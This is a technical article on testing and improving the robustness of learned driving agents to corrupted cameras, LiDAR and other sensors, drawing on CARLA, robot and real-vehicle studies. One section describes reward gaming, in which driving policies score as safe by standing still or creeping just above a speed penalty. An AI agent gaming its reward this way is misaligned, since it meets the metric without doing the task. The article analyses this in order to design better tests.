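An agent with a *world model* has a way to notice that an image is wrong. A world model is a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. In DreamerV3, a widely used example, one time step runs as follows:

1. The program updates a memory, h, from the previous memory, the previous summary of the scene and the last action.
2. From h alone, it predicts the new summary, z, as a probability distribution p(z | h).
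3. The camera image x arrives, and the program computes a second distribution, q(z | h, x), which takes the image into account.
4. The policy chooses an action from h and a sample of z drawn from q.

The *surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which also appears in the smoothness penalty. Suppose z records only whether there is a car ahead, and the model predicts one with a probability of 90%. The surprise is 0 if the image leaves that probability unchanged, and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76, if the image lowers it to 10%.

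In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) measured surprise over 15,000 steps at each of several noise levels and found that it rose with noise intensity. But real events also raise surprise. An earlier paper from the same group, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025), uses world models to detect sudden changes in the environment's behaviour as well as its appearance. High surprise alone therefore does not distinguish a faulty camera from a child running into the road, and an agent that discards the image would lose sight of the child.

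### Rejecting an image and driving on the prediction

The 2025 method for an agent with one camera partly avoids this problem, because it rejects images that look unfamiliar instead of images that the model did not expect next. It works in five steps:

1. The program compresses the new image and rebuilds it without using the memory h. It then averages the absolute difference between the two versions over all pixels. The network has learned to rebuild only the kind of image it trained on, so a badly corrupted image produces a large difference.
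2. It rejects the image if this difference reaches a threshold, set at five standard deviations from the average in normal driving.
3. After a rejection, the agent enters *predictive mode*. The policy acts on the world model's predicted summary, and the image does not enter the memory.
4. If the program accepts the image, it replaces it with the model's own reconstruction, this time using the memory. This can remove light noise.
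5. When the program accepts an image after a spell in predictive mode, it realigns the memory with that image, because the prediction may have drifted from the true state of the road.

This check rejects anything that the network rebuilds badly, whether the cause is a fault or a real object. A scene with a child on the road can pass if similar scenes appeared in training, but one with an overturned lorry might be rejected.

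The threshold discards few good images. Whatever the distribution of differences, at most one clean image in 26 can lie five standard deviations or more above the average. If the differences are normally distributed, about one in 3.5 million will. The engineer needs only images from clean driving to set the threshold, and does not have to guess which faults will occur. However, moderately corrupted images still get through, and step 4 has to handle them.

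### Five corruptions in CARLA

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on three CARLA tasks: driving on a four-lane road, turning right and obeying a stop sign. They used five corruptions:

- Chromatic aberration shifts the colour channels against each other, which leaves coloured fringes.
- Gaussian noise changes every pixel at random.
- Glare whitens the whole image.
- Jitter changes brightness and contrast at random.
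- Occlusion hides random regions.

Each corruption varied in intensity and in *proportion*, the share of images affected during an episode. The comparison methods were plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours) and HRSSM, a world model that learns to keep only information relevant to the task.

On the four-lane road, rejection scored highest with all five corruptions and avoided the large negative scores that the other methods reached under heavy corruption. The paper shows this comparison only in surface plots, so it gives no exact intensity or proportion at which plain DreamerV3, the median filter or HRSSM fails. Its numerical results are for variants of the rejection method, also on the four-lane road.

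Two of these variants replace the check in step 1. One rejects images with high surprise, and the other uses a classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise, to tell good images from bad. The table gives average scores at two proportions.

| Corruption | Classifier, 75% of images | Classifier, 87.5% | Surprise, 75% | Surprise, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 391 | 242 | 164 |
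| Occlusion | 484 | 229 | 276 | 258 |
| Chromatic aberration | −188 | −439 | 106 | −18 |
| Glare | −578 | −717 | 100 | 55 |
| Jitter | −466 | −1,237 | 72 | 39 |

The classifier's average score turns negative at or before 75% with chromatic aberration, glare and jitter. It does best on Gaussian noise, the only corruption in its training, and copes with occlusion. The surprise check, trained without any examples of corruption, scores lower where the classifier succeeds, but its only negative average is −18, for chromatic aberration at 87.5%. A fault detector trained on one known fault may therefore be worse than a general check when the fault changes. The scores vary widely (242 ± 288 for surprise under Gaussian noise), so small differences in the table mean little, but the classifier's failures are much larger than that.

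For all methods in the main comparison, increasing the proportion of corrupted images did more harm than increasing the intensity of the corruption. The variants show the same pattern. When the proportion rose from 75% to 87.5%, the surprise check's average over the five corruptions fell by 37%, from 159 to 100. Another variant kept the original check but cleaned accepted images by blending them with the model's prediction. Its average fell by 16%, from 322 to 270, when the intensity rose from 0.625 to 0.75.

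The length of the gaps between good images may explain this. If the program picks the corrupted images independently, the chance that 15 in a row are bad is 1.3% (0.75¹⁵) when 75% of images are corrupted, and 13.5% when 87.5% are. Stronger corruption also does no further harm to driving once an image is rejected, since the policy no longer uses that image.

The score is total reward, so an agent that avoids crashes by hardly moving could also finish slightly above zero. Collision rates and distances driven would show whether rejection kept the car driving or only prevented crashes.

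### When every image or every sensor is bad

In predictive mode, the agent drives on an estimate of the road that gets steadily worse. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam measured this in a CARLA agent whose world model has the same basic design as DreamerV3. They trained a small network, a *probe*, to tell from the model's internal state whether there was an obstacle. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a random state with an obstacle than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 with camera images, but fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps when the model continued on its own predictions, losing 40% of the margin over guessing. The result comes from a single training run, so other models may lose the information faster or more slowly.

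A car that enters the road after the last good image is a harder problem, because the model has no evidence of it. If every image is bad, the agent never leaves predictive mode, and its predictions soon bear little resemblance to the actual traffic. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that a policy could then carry out a cautious manoeuvre, such as pulling over, because rejection keeps corrupted images out of the predicted state. Their experiments do not include such a manoeuvre.

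An agent with several sensors can switch to one that still works. The multi-sensor version of the method randomly blanks inputs during training so that the agent gets used to missing sensors. During driving, it computes the surprise for each sensor alone and ranks the sensors. It then blanks the most surprising sensor, the two most surprising, and so on, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven inputs, this takes 14 evaluations, compared with 128 for trying every combination, and the two searches gave similar scores. The search may keep an input with little information over a more useful one, because such an input rarely conflicts with the prediction.

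The researchers corrupted up to five inputs in CARLA with Gaussian noise, glare, jitter or delay. Plain DreamerV3's score often fell to zero or below as more inputs were corrupted, while the new method's score fell much less. Under Gaussian noise, the new method roughly matched an agent trained on that noise, even though it had not trained on it. Delay hurt every agent, perhaps because an old image looks normal. Delay also hurt the Gran Turismo agents. When the game ran in real time instead of waiting for their commands, the share of laps that beat the human record fell from 94% to 69%.

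At least one input stayed clean in every test, so the study does not show what happens when all of them fail. The inputs also overlap in a way that a real car's sensors do not. Four of the seven are views from above that the simulator draws from its own data, and some of these show the surrounding cars. An agent that loses its camera and LiDAR but keeps one of those views may still be able to locate them. A stricter test would use only inputs from sensors that a real car can carry and corrupt all of them in some episodes.

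Sensors are more likely to all fail at once when their failures share a cause. If a camera and a LiDAR are each unusable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are unusable 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's failures come from the same heavy snow, both are unusable about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

### Weighting each region of an image

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera and LiDAR system that estimates how reliable each region is, so that one patch of mud doesn't mean discarding a camera's whole image. The system learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, using about 300,000 frames that CARLA's autopilot recorded with access to the simulator's exact data.

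During training, a program adds one of eight camera faults or five LiDAR faults and records the damage to each pixel as a number M, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The network outputs an uncertainty V for each pixel, and training pushes it towards

V = V_clean × exp(αM),

where V_clean is its uncertainty for the undamaged input. For most outputs α is 3, so the uncertainty of a destroyed pixel should be e³, or about 20 times, the clean value.

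The system then multiplies the features from each region by exp(−ηV), where V is the region's uncertainty and η is a positive number learned in training. If a clean region keeps 80% of its strength, a region with ten times the uncertainty keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A second weight sets how much the system relies on the camera and how much on LiDAR, with at least 15% for each.

Tao and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, with a fault in every frame and three runs per condition. TransFuser, the strongest competing system, also combines camera and LiDAR but does not estimate their reliability.

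| Faulty sensor | Driving score, TransFuser | Driving score, new system | Route completed, new system | Infraction score, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 91.2% | 0.51 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 92.5% | 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 | 86.8% | 0.47 |

The new system led by 13.7 points when both sensors were faulty, which is about 2.6 standard errors, and by just under two standard errors in each of the other two conditions. Chance is a less likely explanation because the system led in all three. But an infraction score of 0.47 is roughly what one and a half collisions with vehicles would produce under CARLA's older formula, so even the best system was far from safe.

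The paper reports no score with clean sensors, so how much the faults reduced performance is unknown. It also does not state whether TransFuser was trained with the simulated faults. If TransFuser was not, some of the lead over it may come from training with faults rather than from the weights.

In a further experiment, switching off the weights in the same network raised the typical error in the planned path from roughly 0.3 m to 1.3 m when about half of both inputs was damaged. This probably overstates the benefit of the weights. The later layers were trained on features that the weights had reduced, so switching the weights off gave them features about two to four times as strong as usual, even from clean sensors.

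How the system divides trust between the camera and LiDAR also causes problems when both sensors fail. The two shares always add up to one, so a large fall in trust in the LiDAR raises the camera's share even if the camera is damaged too. In tests with both inputs damaged, the camera's share kept rising as the damage grew.

### Driving well and reporting uncertainty

For six of the 13 faults, the strongest third of test frames also had a higher average severity than anything in training. Severity is the average of M over the whole input.

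| Fault | Training severity | Test severity | Uncertainty compared with clean | Change in the sensor's share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 5–30% | 59% | 11.8 times | −0.02 |
| Patches of image noise | 10–40% | 45% | 5.8 times | −0.01 |
| Overexposed patches | 10–45% | 70% | 22.8 times | −0.09 |
| Motion blur | 23–68% | 91% | 29.1 times | −0.07 |
| Colour shift | 1–7% | 11% | 1.1 times | 0.00 |
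| Blocked wedge of LiDAR | 8–25% | 64% | 37.7 times | −0.33 |

The system clearly detected five of these faults. Dirt on the lens hardly changed how much the system relied on the camera overall, because that depends on the more reliable regions, which local dirt doesn't affect. The weights for individual regions are meant to handle the dirt.

These figures show that the system reports uncertainty at unseen severities, but not that it still drives well there. The closed-loop scores include some severities beyond the training range, but Tao and colleagues do not report those results separately. A system can crash even while reporting high uncertainty, but crashing without reporting any is worse because nothing would trigger a backup system to take over. Colour shift could be such a case, or it could be harmless, since the network may ignore small changes of colour. Only driving scores under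 colour shift could show which is true.

The system also produces a single alarm value, U, for the whole planned path. Training minimises

E / U + 2 ln U,

where E is the average error of the planned points. The expression is smallest when U = E/2, so if the path is typically 2 m off, the alarm should settle at 1 m. This makes the alarm easy to interpret, but only for faults that resemble those in training. The paper gives no figures for how often the alarm rises before a crash. It also reports that when a sensor's signal is lost completely, the system can no longer pick out reliable regions, and it recommends a separate health signal or a fallback policy for that case.

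A tester should therefore plot both driving performance and alarm performance against severity. Suppose that 30 of 100 episodes at some severity end in a collision. If the alarm sounds early enough that it would have stopped the car in 24 of those, and also sounds in 10 of the 70 safe episodes, it catches 80% of the failures and gives a false alarm in 14% of the safe episodes. An agent that drives badly at that severity could still be acceptable if it stops safely when the alarm sounds.

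### What redundancy and memory can repair

A second sensor can replace only information that it also collects. LiDAR can measure the distance to a car that mud hides from the camera, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a system with only LiDAR often drove through red lights, even where it could follow the road.

Memory of a place can help a driving system with parts of the scene that do not move. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave driving systems stored street-level images of the route ahead, one every 5 m for about 100 m. These systems do not use reinforcement learning, and the benchmark scores planned paths without running a full closed loop. The researchers placed pictures of real dirt and frost over the camera images and measured a combined score for safety, progress and comfort.

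| Camera image | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Stored images cut the loss in score under heavy mud from 53.2% to 32.5%, but under frost only from 22.9% to 21.6%. The higher score under frost therefore comes almost entirely from better driving in general. When Yeon and colleagues replaced the stored images with images from the wrong place, 500 m away, the score with a clean camera fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above that of the system without memory. The score of a version without a fallback for bad memories fell from 47.9 to 38.5, well below that of the system without memory.

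Stored images show lanes, crossings and stop signs, but not current traffic. In the harder stage of the benchmark, with clean camera images, adding stored images lowered the score for avoiding at-fault collisions in three of four driving systems. The largest fall was from 91.8 to 87.2, in a system whose progress score rose from 59.0 to 70.5. Better information about the road may have helped that system drive further without helping it avoid other cars.

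If all sensors fail, neither a map nor a world model can show a car that has just entered the road, so the agent has to stop. Stopping from 15 m/s on a dry road takes about 2.2 seconds, or 22 steps for an agent that acts ten times a second. Kwon and colleagues' obstacle probe had already lost 40% of its advantage over guessing after 15 steps.

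## Finding out why an agent fails at high severity

A severity curve shows the level at which an agent starts to fail but not why, and different causes need different remedies. Training on a wider range of disturbances can help an agent that was never trained on such readings, but not one whose readings no longer show where the other cars are. The most useful severity for diagnosis is close to the sharp fall in performance, where the agent still succeeds in some episodes and the tester can compare them with the failures. This is around ε = 0.07 for CARRL and somewhere between 10% and 20% of pixels blacked out for the Gran Turismo agents.

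### Whether the observation still holds enough information

Suppose an agent follows another car in traffic where the gap is 20 m on average, with a standard deviation of 5 m. The agent can learn this much in training, before it takes any reading. A distance sensor then supplies a reading with a random error of standard deviation σ. If gaps and errors both follow normal distributions, the smallest uncertainty that any method can reach is

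u = 1 / √(1/5² + 1/σ²).

| Sensor noise σ | Remaining uncertainty u | Lowest possible error rate on "is the gap under 20 m?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.0 m | 6% |
| 5 m | 3.5 m | 25% |
| 20 m | 4.9 m | 42% |
| 20 m, average of 16 independent readings | 3.5 m | 25% |

Guessing gives an error rate of 50% on this question. With 20 m of noise, an agent that uses a single reading does barely better, however long it trains. An agent with memory can average 16 readings, which cuts the noise to 20/√16 = 5 m and the uncertainty to 3.5 m. At ten readings a second this takes 1.6 seconds, and the agent has to correct for any change in the gap during that time.

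If the error is instead a bias that stays constant within each episode but varies between episodes with the same standard deviation of 20 m, 16 readings give no more information than one, and the uncertainty stays at 4.9 m. The agent then needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or an object at a known distance.

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) generalise this kind of calculation. They define a measure of the task-relevant information a sensor provides and prove that it caps the expected reward of any policy, both for a single decision and for a sequence of decisions. They computed the cap for three tasks, including obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor, and compared it with the scores of actual controllers. If a failing agent scores close to such a cap, retraining can gain little. A score far below the cap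 is harder to interpret, because the true limit may be well below the computed one.

### Comparing the agent with three others

Nobody can write down such a formula for a camera image of a busy junction. A tester can get a rougher answer by running three other drivers on the same routes, with the same traffic seeds:

- an agent that receives the true state, including cars the sensors cannot detect;
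- a specialist agent, trained at exactly the test severity;
- a rule-based controller that receives the same disturbed observations as the failing agent.

| True-state agent | Specialist | Rule-based controller | Likely cause of the failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The task is too hard even with perfect sensors | Easier traffic or a longer time limit |
| Good | Good | Good or poor | The training range was too narrow | Training at higher severities |
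| Good | Poor | Good | Poor learning, since usable information was there | Longer training, memory, a different method |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The disturbance probably destroyed the information | A better or second sensor, or lower speed |

The conclusion in the last row is the least certain, because the specialist may have learned badly and the rules may be crude. Computing an information limit, where possible, helps to confirm it.

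Real results usually have several causes, and the comparisons can divide the loss among them. In the invented left-turn matrix used earlier, the agent trained without noise lost 73 points at 4 m of noise, 48 because it had not trained at that level. The other 25 come from lost information or poor learning. If a rule-based controller that averages the last ten readings reached 82%, against the specialist's 72%, at least 10 of those 25 points would be due to poor learning and at most 15 to lost information.

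A controller with memory has an advantage over a policy without it. To find out whether the specialist fails because it lacks memory, the tester can give it the same ten readings as the controller and retrain it.

### Duration and strength

Two disturbances of equal strength can do very different amounts of harm if one lasts longer. The heading sensor example showed this with arithmetic, and *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a robot benchmark, tested it on three vision-language-action models, which turn video and a written description into movement commands. Each model steered a simulated robot that had to follow a person through buildings, in 2,102 episodes of up to 300 steps.

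The researchers moved the robot without altering the camera images, so the camera correctly showed where the robot ended up. The disturbances affected motion and target visibility, and were not faults in a car's sensors. The results are useful here for the design of the test and as indirect evidence about duration.

A steady push moved the robot in one direction throughout an episode. Gusts moved it by the same typical distance per step, but their direction and size varied with a correlation time of four steps. A third disturbance turned the robot slightly to one side whenever it moved. Two more turned it far enough for the person to leave the camera's view, either in one step or over three to five steps. The table shows what share of its clean success each model lost at the highest severity. For the two kinds of target loss, it counts only episodes in which the loss occurred.

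| Disturbance | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady push | 66% | 47% | 59% |
| Gusts of equal size | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Steady turn to one side | 54% | 7% | 80% |
| Target lost at once | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| Target lost gradually | 69% | 44% | 90% |

The steady push reduced every model's performance much more than gusts did. Gusts largely cancel out, so in a typical episode they moved the robot a net distance of about 9 or 10 of its own steps, compared with 28 to 36 for the push. At the lowest severity, however, pushes and gusts did similar damage in several of the nine combinations of model and scene collection, and in one of them LightNav-0 did slightly worse with gusts. A test at mild severity could therefore miss the effect of duration.

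The ranking of the models also changed with the disturbance. OmTrackVLA lost less than Uni-NaVid under a steady push but far more under a steady turn. This is partly because the turn acted only when the robot moved forward, which OmTrackVLA did on 96% of its steps and Uni-NaVid on 57%. Less exposure to the turn cannot explain LightNav-0's small loss, because it moved on 80% of its steps. LightNav-0 lost the least under the first three disturbances, but Uni-NaVid kept more of its success when the target vanished at once.

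Spreading a disturbance over more time can also make it milder. Both kinds of target loss turned the robot by the same total angle, but all three models did better when the turn took several steps, which gave them more chance to react while the person was still in view. The lasting disturbance did more harm than the sudden one when the two were equal in size per step, but less when they were equal in total size.

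The formula behind the gusts gives testers of driving agents a simple way to vary duration alone:

e_t = a e_{t−1} + σ √(1 − a²) ξ_t, with a = exp(−1/τ).

Here e_t is the sensor error at step t, ξ_t is a fresh random number with standard deviation 1, and τ is roughly the number of steps over which errors stay similar. σ is the typical size of the error, whatever the value of τ. A very small τ gives fresh noise at every step, and a τ much longer than the episode gives a constant bias. In the gap example, with σ = 20 m and τ = 4, 16 readings give less information than three independent ones would, so the uncertainty falls only to 4.6 m, rather than the 3.5 m that 16 independent readings would give.

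Combining three values of σ (error strength) with three of τ (how long errors last) gives nine tests. If the agent copes with strong errors that change quickly but fails with weaker ones that last, it already averages out noise well. More random noise in training is unlikely to help, and the agent needs a way to detect bias instead. If it fails at every duration once σ is large, it is more useful to check the information limit and the specialist.

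### Information that the policy has but does not use

A policy can also fail even when its internal state contains the information it needs. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this after the robot had turned and lost sight of the person it was tracking. To recover, the robot had to turn back the other way.

The first test was a variant of the true-state comparison. After the loss, a scripted controller took over and turned the robot using its ordinary commands. One version of the controller was given the true direction of the rotation, and the other chose between the two directions at random. After a sudden loss, the version given the true direction found the person again within 20 steps 36 to 43 percentage points more often than the random version, depending on the model. The robot was therefore physically able to recover, and knowing the direction was enough to make recovery much more likely.

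The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks, to read the direction from the three models' internal states, and this worked for all three. Yet after a sudden loss, the models turned the correct way only slightly more often than chance.

A signal that can be decoded from a model does not necessarily influence its action, so the team also replayed each event with the rotation mirrored and copied only the decoded direction from the mirrored run into the original. At each layer, this produced less than 3% of the mirrored run's effect on the robot's turn. Copying the model's whole decision state produced 73–100% of the effect in the later layers, so the method could detect an influence where there was one. The probes and the copying covered only linear encodings of the direction, and the models may use it in a nonlinear form.

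This matches the "poor learning" row of the table, and further training did help. The team retrained Uni-NaVid on data that included random rotations and amounted to 1.7% of its original training set. From the same starting situation, the retrained versions succeeded more often than the original model, by 5 to 8 percentage points after a sudden loss and 12 to 22 points after a gradual one. None improved significantly under the steady push, which the extra training did not include. The size of these gains is uncertain because each version was trained only once.

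For a driving agent, the same procedure would test whether the policy's internal state contains the position of a car that fog has almost hidden, and whether changing that position in the internal state changes the braking. If the position can be read from the internal state but has no effect on the braking, a better camera will not fix the fault.

### Combined shifts

An agent may pass every test with a single disturbance and fail when two occur together. Unfamiliar traffic alone multiplied the self-play policy's collisions even though the policy received exact positions, so adding noise to those positions could raise collisions much further. The four runs suggested earlier for rain are a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of a few conditions, each either on or off. Three conditions need eight runs. The collision rates below are invented and assume 1,000 episodes per run.

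| Position noise | Unfamiliar drivers | Low grip | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | No | 4% |
| No | No | Yes | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 22% |

If the effects of noise and unfamiliar drivers simply added up, the rate would be 2 + 3 + 2 = 7%. The actual rate is 14%, so the combination adds another 7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the episodes are independent. Noise and low grip together give 7%, one point above the additive 6%, and that difference could easily be chance. The tester should therefore look first at noise combined with unfamiliar drivers. A plausible explanation is that the agent fills gaps in poor readings with its expectations of how other cars behave, and those expectations are wrong for the new drivers. Running the specialist and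 the true-state agent in that combination would help to check this.

Adding the percentage points lost to each disturbance is a good way to estimate their combined effect only when failures are rare. Suppose each of two disturbances alone cuts the success rate from 96% to 48%. Adding the losses gives a predicted success rate of zero for the pair, but two independent effects would each halve the rate and leave 24%. At high severity, it is fairer to compare the measured success rate for the pair with the undisturbed rate multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent keeps under each disturbance.

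A fourth condition doubles the number of runs to 16. The tester can halve this by keeping only the runs in which an even number of conditions is on, but then can't tell certain pairs of interactions apart.

### What slowing and stopping can achieve

Driving more slowly can make up for lost information. In the gap example, suppose the car ahead is stationary, the agent's best estimate of the gap is 20 m, and the agent accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that its stopping distance exceeds the true gap. It must then plan for a shorter gap, d, equal to 20 m minus 3.09 times the uncertainty. If it brakes immediately at 7.6 m/s², its highest safe speed is √(2 × 7.6 × d).

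| Sensor noise, one reading | Gap to plan for | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 17.0 m | 16.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 9.1 m | 11.7 m/s |
| 20 m | 5.0 m | 8.7 m/s |

An agent with a nearly useless sensor can thus still drive safely at a little over half the speed, as long as its expectation of the traffic is correct. Slowing down also gives the agent more readings per metre. Averaging 16 readings takes 1.6 seconds, during which the car travels 24 m at 15 m/s, which is past the obstacle, but only 8 m at 5 m/s.

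An agent can learn this kind of caution in training. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, trained a PPO policy on a map of its surroundings that extended at most 30 m in any direction. The policy limited its speed in training even when the program requested more than 40 km/h. The researchers think the short map is the reason, because under its braking limits the car needs 28.4 m to stop from 35 km/h. With the same limits, a view of only 15 m would allow about 25 km/h. But to slow down in response to a shorter view, the agent has to recognise that its view has shrunk. If fog hides an obstacle and the map shows open road instead of marking the area as unknown, the agent has no reason to slow down.

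Stopping is a limited remedy, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction or on a motorway is a hazard, and it eventually has to move again. *CRRL* (2026), which studies how driving systems recover from a stall, found that this restart can fail. After a recovery manoeuvre moved the car, the policy repeated the actions that had stalled it, so the car alternated between stalling and recovering. On several measures, the policy did worse with the recovery manoeuvres than without them, especially on a straight road.

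A backup controller doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty reading as the policy. In *ADAPT*, Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017) paired a learned policy with a second controller that steers the system back to its planned path. In simulations of a car and a robot arm whose dynamics differed from training, the pair earned 50–300% more reward than the policy alone. But the second controller calculates its corrections from the measured position, so if that reading is 2 m off, it will guide the car to a path 2 m from the correct one.

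### Scoring as safe by hardly driving

A car that never moves causes no collisions, so training can settle on standing still. To prevent this, Steinecker and colleagues started with mild collision penalties and raised them over the first 2% of training, so that the agent learned to drive before mistakes were heavily penalised. Sun and colleagues gave speeds below 0.02 m/s the same penalty of 100 as a collision, once ten seconds had passed. A car creeping at 0.03 m/s would escape this penalty while covering only 1.5 m in a 50-second episode. Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues anticipated this problem in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) and added a second penalty for speeds below 0.2 m/s.

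These rewards apply in training, and a disturbance can still make the trained policy stop, so the test scores need to show when this happens. Suppose agent A drives 500 m in each of 100 episodes and has five collisions, while agent B stops after 20 m in each of 100 episodes and has one. B has a lower collision rate per episode (1% against 5%) but five times as many collisions per kilometre (0.5 against 0.1).

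Distance alone can mislead too, since an agent may drive safely up to a junction and never enter it. The tester can also run a dummy policy that always brakes. If the dummy's safety score is close to the agent's at some severity, the agent's score there is not evidence of skill.

### Evidence from physical vehicles

Few tests of reinforcement-learned drivers use physical vehicles, and most of those do not disturb the sensors. Chalaki and colleagues used a 1:25 scale model city, where two groups of small cars approached a roundabout from different entrances. Learned policies controlled the lead car in each group. The researchers trained seven policies in simulation with PPO, some with random noise and others against an adversary whose reward was the negative of the policy's. Either kind of disturbance could affect the observations, the commands or both.

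| Training | Trials | Crashes | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned cars, only a model of human driving | 47 | 0 | 23.6 s |
| No noise | 32 | 0 | 22.8 s |
| Random noise on observations | 18 | 0 | 23.0 s |
| Random noise on commands | 37 | 0 | 23.1 s |
| Random noise on both | 26 | 0 | 25.8 s |
| Adversary on observations | 26 | 10 | 21.4 s |
| Adversary on commands | 23 | 0 | 22.1 s |
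| Adversary on both | 29 | 0 | 22.1 s |

Adversarial training gave shorter travel times than random noise, which is the improvement the paper reports. But the policy trained against altered observations alone was the only one to crash. It accelerated especially fast, and its two cars hit each other. Since the policy trained without noise never crashed, the results show no safety benefit from any form of noise. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so the crashes may reflect one bad training run. A policy with no crashes in 29 trials could also still have a true crash rate of almost 10%.

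In the test, a motion-capture system measured the cars' positions, and the disturbance was a random delay of up to four seconds before each group set off. The study shows that training against altered observations can produce a dangerous policy on real hardware, but because the test did not include sensor noise, it does not show how any of these policies would perform with a bad sensor.

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained camera policies with PPO in CARLA and let them steer a passenger car at 15 to 30 km/h. They tested ten types of model on nine routes in more than 400 drives, with a safety driver who took over whenever a situation looked risky. Among policies that drove reasonably well, the simulator score poorly predicted how far the car drove without help. If that also holds with disturbances,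 simulated severity curves may rank agents in the wrong order for real roads.

Varied training images seemed to help, since the model trained with the fewest variations in weather, image quality and camera noise was the worst of the ten. Two models trained with varied steering response, delays and noisy speed readings also drove poorly, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without. The researchers suspect that these variations did not match the real car. They report no results by weather, so we can't tell from the drives whether any model coped with rain or glare.

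On one training route in that study, the agent was rewarded for following a line that ran over a kerb, and the real car drove over the kerb too. This failure had nothing to do with sensors, but a tester who saw it only in rain might have blamed the rain. That is a good reason to repeat every failed test in clear conditions.

Steinecker and colleagues ran the clearest test in rain. In their system, a separate network turns camera and LiDAR data into a map of drivable ground and obstacles, and the policy drives from that map. They ran the same policy on two full-size vehicles around a 3 km track with barriers, hairpin bends and tall grass, but no moving traffic. The first vehicle drove three laps in dry daylight. The second drove in the rain in the evening, and on its third lap it stopped in front of a narrow gap that it had driven through on the previous lap. The map now showed too little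 room, most likely because of the rain and fading light.

The policy responded sensibly to a false obstacle, so this failure was in the perception network. The opposite error, a real obstacle missing from the map, would have been much more dangerous. The second vehicle drove about 8 km, so even if it had no collisions, its true rate could still be about one collision every 3 km. The vehicle, camera mounting, light and weather all differed between the two sets of laps, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rain.

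The same team ran a version of the true-state comparison on a simpler paved track. They drove both vehicles first with the map from their sensors and then with an identical map from survey data. The average distance between the two vehicles' paths fell from 12.4 cm to 7.8 cm, and the average difference in speed fell from 0.32 to 0.15 m/s. Roughly half of the difference in speed therefore came from what the vehicles sensed, and the rest from the vehicles themselves.

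Three other demonstrations provide little evidence about degraded sensors, because neither the demonstrations nor the papers' abstracts focus on them. Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, transferred a lane-following policy to a small robot. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, beat expert human drivers with a model racing car. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (2022) includes an off-road demonstration in which a passenger-size vehicle avoided a rock. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) covers sun, cloud and rain on real streets in Cambridge, but that car learned by imitation.

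Published tests of a reinforcement-learned driver on a real vehicle in fog, in direct glare or with a failed sensor are hard to find, although companies may have unpublished results. It is therefore unknown whether agents fail at similar severities in a simulator and on a road. The usual simulated disturbances may also be too mild. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* presents random LiDAR noise as a test of robustness to conditions such as rain and fog, but real fog can shorten or remove many readings at once, for minutes at a time.

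A closed track with sprinklers would allow a fairer test than the evening laps. The team could alternate dry and wet laps with one vehicle under the same light, and compare the map it senses with a survey of the track. This would separate perception errors from policy errors and show the rainfall at which each begins.
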